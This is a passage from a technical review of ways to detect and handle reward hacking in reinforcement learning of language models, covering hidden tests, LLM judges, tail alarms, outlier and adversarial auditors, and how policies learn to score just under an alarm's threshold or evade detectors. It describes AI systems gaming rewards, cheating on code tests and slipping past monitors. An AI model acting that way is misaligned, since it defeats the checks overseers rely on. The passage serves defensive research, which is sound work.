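An independent grader should have information that the policy couldn't optimize against, such as hidden tests. *EvilGenie* compares hidden tests with language model judges. Three coding agents worked on 154 hard programming problems, with about 30% of the tests hidden. Fourteen runs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each of those four failed only one hidden test, so a run that fails several is more suspicious.

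The judges did better. GPT-5 read the problem and the final code of 308 runs, 12 of which were reward hacks. It missed two hacks and raised three false alarms, and all but one of these errors came from problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. These numbers probably overstate the judge's accuracy somewhat, because people reviewed mainly the runs that some detector had flagged. Contest problems are also short, and *EvilGenie* mentions another study in which judges did substantially worse on larger software projects.

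A second reward model is a weaker check if it was trained on the same data as the first. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) blame shared training biases for the poor results of a defense that relies on disagreement between reward models.

Reading a rollout takes more work than the other checks, but it can reveal how the rollout got its score. For instance, a kernel that the program defines but never calls is easy to spot in the code. The reader also has to decide whether the designers would accept the method, which can't be determined from the score.

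### How many flagged rollouts are exploits

Even a good alarm can produce mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Let h be the hack rate, d the share of exploits that the alarm flags, and f the share of other rollouts that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the share of true exploits among flagged rollouts is

h · d / (h · d + (1 − h) · f)

Suppose the alarm flags 90% of exploits and one in 1,000 other rollouts, and a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged rollout. The table covers 100,000 rollouts, or about 98 training steps of 1,024 rollouts each.

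| Hack rate | Exploits flagged | Others flagged | Share of true exploits | Reading time per exploit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 99 | 90% | 11 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% | 21 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% | 19 hours |

An early warning has to work under the conditions in the lower rows of the table, where nearly all flags are false. So reviewers who judge the alarm by its first weeks may stop reading its flags just before they become useful.

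A stricter threshold helps a great deal if the exploits score far above it. At a hack rate of 1 in 10,000, lowering the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 raises the share of flags that are exploits from 8% to 90%. But a stricter threshold can't filter out real advances that score as high as exploits. If the two are equally common, at most about half of the flags will be exploits.

An automatic second check also saves time. *EvilGenie* cites METR's figures for a monitor used on GPT-5, which missed 16.7% of reward hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. If a judge with these error rates read the 109 flagged rollouts in the third row, about 12 would remain, and 62% of those would be exploits. The reading time would fall from 18 hours to 2, but the judge would miss one or two exploits. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the alarm's, which is optimistic, since both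 may flag a brilliant solution.

METR's monitor had a much easier task on its own. It found 18 reward hacks in 789 runs (2.3%). With the error rates above, it would flag about 15 hacks and 35 honest runs, so about 30% of its flags would be correct.

Reviewers can read a random sample of the flagged rollouts instead of all of them. If 8% of the flagged rollouts contain an exploit, reading 35 takes about six hours and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Once a reviewer understands the exploit, a text search can often find other rollouts that use it.

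### Has anyone tested a tail alarm?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) treats detecting reward hacking as anomaly detection. In its benchmark, Polynomaly, a detector is given a trusted policy and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. The policies control simulated traffic or choose COVID-19 measures. One author labeled them by their average true reward over 5 to 32 rollouts and left out the ambiguous ones. The benchmark therefore tests whether a detector can recognize a bad policy, which is easier than finding the first few exploits by a policy that mostly behaves well.

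The closest thing to a tested tail alarm is one of the six detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). It flags any episode whose score is more than three interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile or below the 25th. In 15 simulated games and control tasks, 75% of its flags were correct (*precision*), and it found 80% of the relevant cases (*recall*).

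These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Experts labeled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them, or about 459. Three other categories account for 90% of these, which leaves about 47 episodes split among the category this detector targets and two more. The paper also lists impossible scores as an indicator of the detector's category, which gives a detector of extreme scores an advantage. Removing the detector from the full system lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.800 to 0.789.

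Another of the six detectors used ten features of the rewards, including skewness, kurtosis and sudden changes. Its precision was 72% and its recall 75%, the lowest of the six. Neither detector fits an extreme value model, and the experiment didn't involve language models. The nearest equivalent for language models is METR's comparison of a score rule with a monitor, which had only five known hacks.

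### Detectors that use more than the score

InfoRM, the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, learns a compressed representation s of each response that keeps mainly what helps to predict human preferences. If the responses from before reinforcement learning have mean μ and covariance Σ in this representation, the squared distance of a new response from them is

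D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This *Mahalanobis distance* gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original responses vary little. If those responses are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each new response. The detector flags responses with p-values below 0.01 and tracks the share flagged. Without any reward hacking, that share should be about 1%, or about ten in a batch of 1,024. The share therefore measures how far hacking has spread, but a flag on a single rollout is not reliable evidence of hacking.

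In tests on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of outlier responses stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in runs with a standard reward model. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacks had much larger distances than normal ones. The main paper gives no false alarm rate, and the method depends on InfoRM's representation, because outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably indicate reward hacking.

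Beigi and colleagues train their detector against an opponent. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while a small classifier called the Auditor learns to recognize its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They then compared 500 honest responses with 500 exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85:

| Average score | Honest responses | Exploits |
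|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Beigi and colleagues call this range of rewards a "reward-blind zone". The proxy rewards are similar partly because of the selection, but the comparison shows that ranking the top scorers by reward would not put the exploits first.

Even so, most of the top-scoring responses were exploits. In a plot of responses with rewards above 0.85, exploits outnumber honest responses by 74 to 32 for sycophancy, 109 to 10 for excessive length and 303 to 2 for cheating on code tests. If the plot is representative, anyone who read a few of these responses would have found an exploit. But by the end of training, 26% to 42% of all outputs were high-scoring and suspicious to the Auditor, so these counts are weak evidence of whether reading top scorers would catch an exploit early.

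The Auditor's average AUC was 0.82. A separate table lists false positive rates of 4.4% to 6.8% and false negative rates of 5.2% to 8.6%. On the same data, those rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results probably come from different test sets. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length detected code exploits only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55. A tail alarm could complement the Auditor on unfamiliar exploits, provided that those exploits score high.

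*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* examines why a response scores well. A program creates five versions of the response with a different format, for example with bullet points instead of paragraphs, and five with reworded or condensed content. It then compares the average drops in the judge's score:

G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

The test flags a response if G is above 0.6, because its score then depends mostly on the format. In one example, a repetitive but neatly structured answer got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Changing its format lowered the score by 0.31, while changing its content raised it by 0.12. According to the paper, G lies between 0 and 1, but this example gives 1.6. The formula works as described only if neither change raises the score.

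The full system also checks whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings and whether the reasoning supports the answer. On 1,200 labeled cases, its precision was 74% and its recall 79%. About 17% of those cases were exploits, far more than an early alarm would face. If only 1% were exploits, precision would fall to about 11% at the reported false positive rate of 6.2%.

The paper reports that, in runs of ten checkpoints, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the trained model's responses less than half the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over a run. The system raised an alarm at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 and at checkpoint 3 with a Llama judge. However, the stated protocol uses the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them, so it is unclear how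 a live system would have performed. Tracking the correlation also requires human ratings, which a reward log doesn't contain.

Human ratings are important for catching exploits that survive a change of format. The format test alone caught only 12% to 18% of the responses that contained confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations, while correlation tracking caught 67% to 71%. A tail alarm needs neither human ratings nor rewritten responses, but it detects these exploits only if the judge scores them unusually high.

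### After a confirmed exploit

The team should repair the grader before going back to an earlier version of the policy. Otherwise, the policy will probably learn the exploit again during training.

A program that runs tests can be fixed completely, but a learned reward model is harder to fix. Beigi and colleagues retrained one on the Hacker's exploits. A Llama model trained with it cheated 32% of the time on the code tasks, down from 57% with the original reward model. The Stanford lab also warns that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect.

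Rescoring the saved rollouts with the repaired grader shows when the exploit first appeared and how far it has spread. If the alarm caught the exploit in the first batch where it appeared, dropping the exploiting rollouts from the update may be enough. The program should drop them before it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight rollouts score −4 and an exploit scores 6. If the program only sets the exploit's advantage to zero afterward, the other seven keep an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages them even though they didn't use the exploit.

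If the policy has already trained on many exploits, it is safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the first one. The repaired grader stops rewarding the exploit, but the policy may keep other bad habits it learned alongside the exploit, as Anthropic's research on misalignment from reward hacking suggests. The later the alarm, the more training has to be discarded. In the earlier example where the odds of an exploit doubled every ten steps, an alarm at a hack rate of 0.3% would mean discarding 49 steps, or about 50,000 rollouts.

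### Why the alarm should not become a penalty

If the alarm automatically lowers the reward of every flagged rollout, the policy can learn to keep exploiting a flaw without setting off the alarm. Suppose the threshold is 4.3 and the policy can exploit the flaw to different degrees, for anything from 1 to 10 points. Without a penalty, training favors the 10-point version, which is easy to see. If flagged rollouts get a reward of zero, training favors a version that scores just under 4.3, which doesn't set off the alarm. The penalty would work against an exploit that always earns 10 points, because it has no version below the threshold.

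This can happen even if the policy has no information about the threshold, because training reinforces rollouts that score 4.2 and discourages those that score 4.5. Wang and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training and often preserve their shared blind spots.

There is some evidence that policies can learn to evade detectors. In one experiment, models were trained to keep exploiting the judge while avoiding detection by the Evaluator Stress Tests. The tests' recall fell from 79% to 69%, and their false positive rate rose from 5% to 12%. Beigi and colleagues also reward the Hacker for fooling the Auditor and keep updating the Auditor when the Hacker succeeds.

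However, penalties based on detectors have worked in several experiments. Beigi and colleagues multiply the proxy reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the response is honest. This slightly increased the share of problems that the Llama model solved and reduced cheating on the code tasks from 57% to 18%, which is still above the 4% rate before reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report whether the Auditor could still detect the remaining cheating. The Evaluator Stress Tests triggered several countermeasures, including a 20% score reduction for responses that exploited the format. Together, these raised the model's win rate with human raters from 52% to 60%.

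InfoRM's distance can also serve as a penalty during training, which improved the responses in GPT-4's comparisons. But the penalty reduces the same distance that the detector measures, so a low share of outliers is no longer independent evidence that the policy has stopped hacking. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because training didn't optimize for them.

A policy can probably evade a tail threshold more easily than these detectors, since it only has to exploit a flaw a little less. It is therefore better to base any automatic penalty on another detector and keep the tail alarm for human reviewers. Automatically dropping every flagged rollout causes a milder form of the same problem. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages exploits above the threshold, but it can still reinforce those below it.
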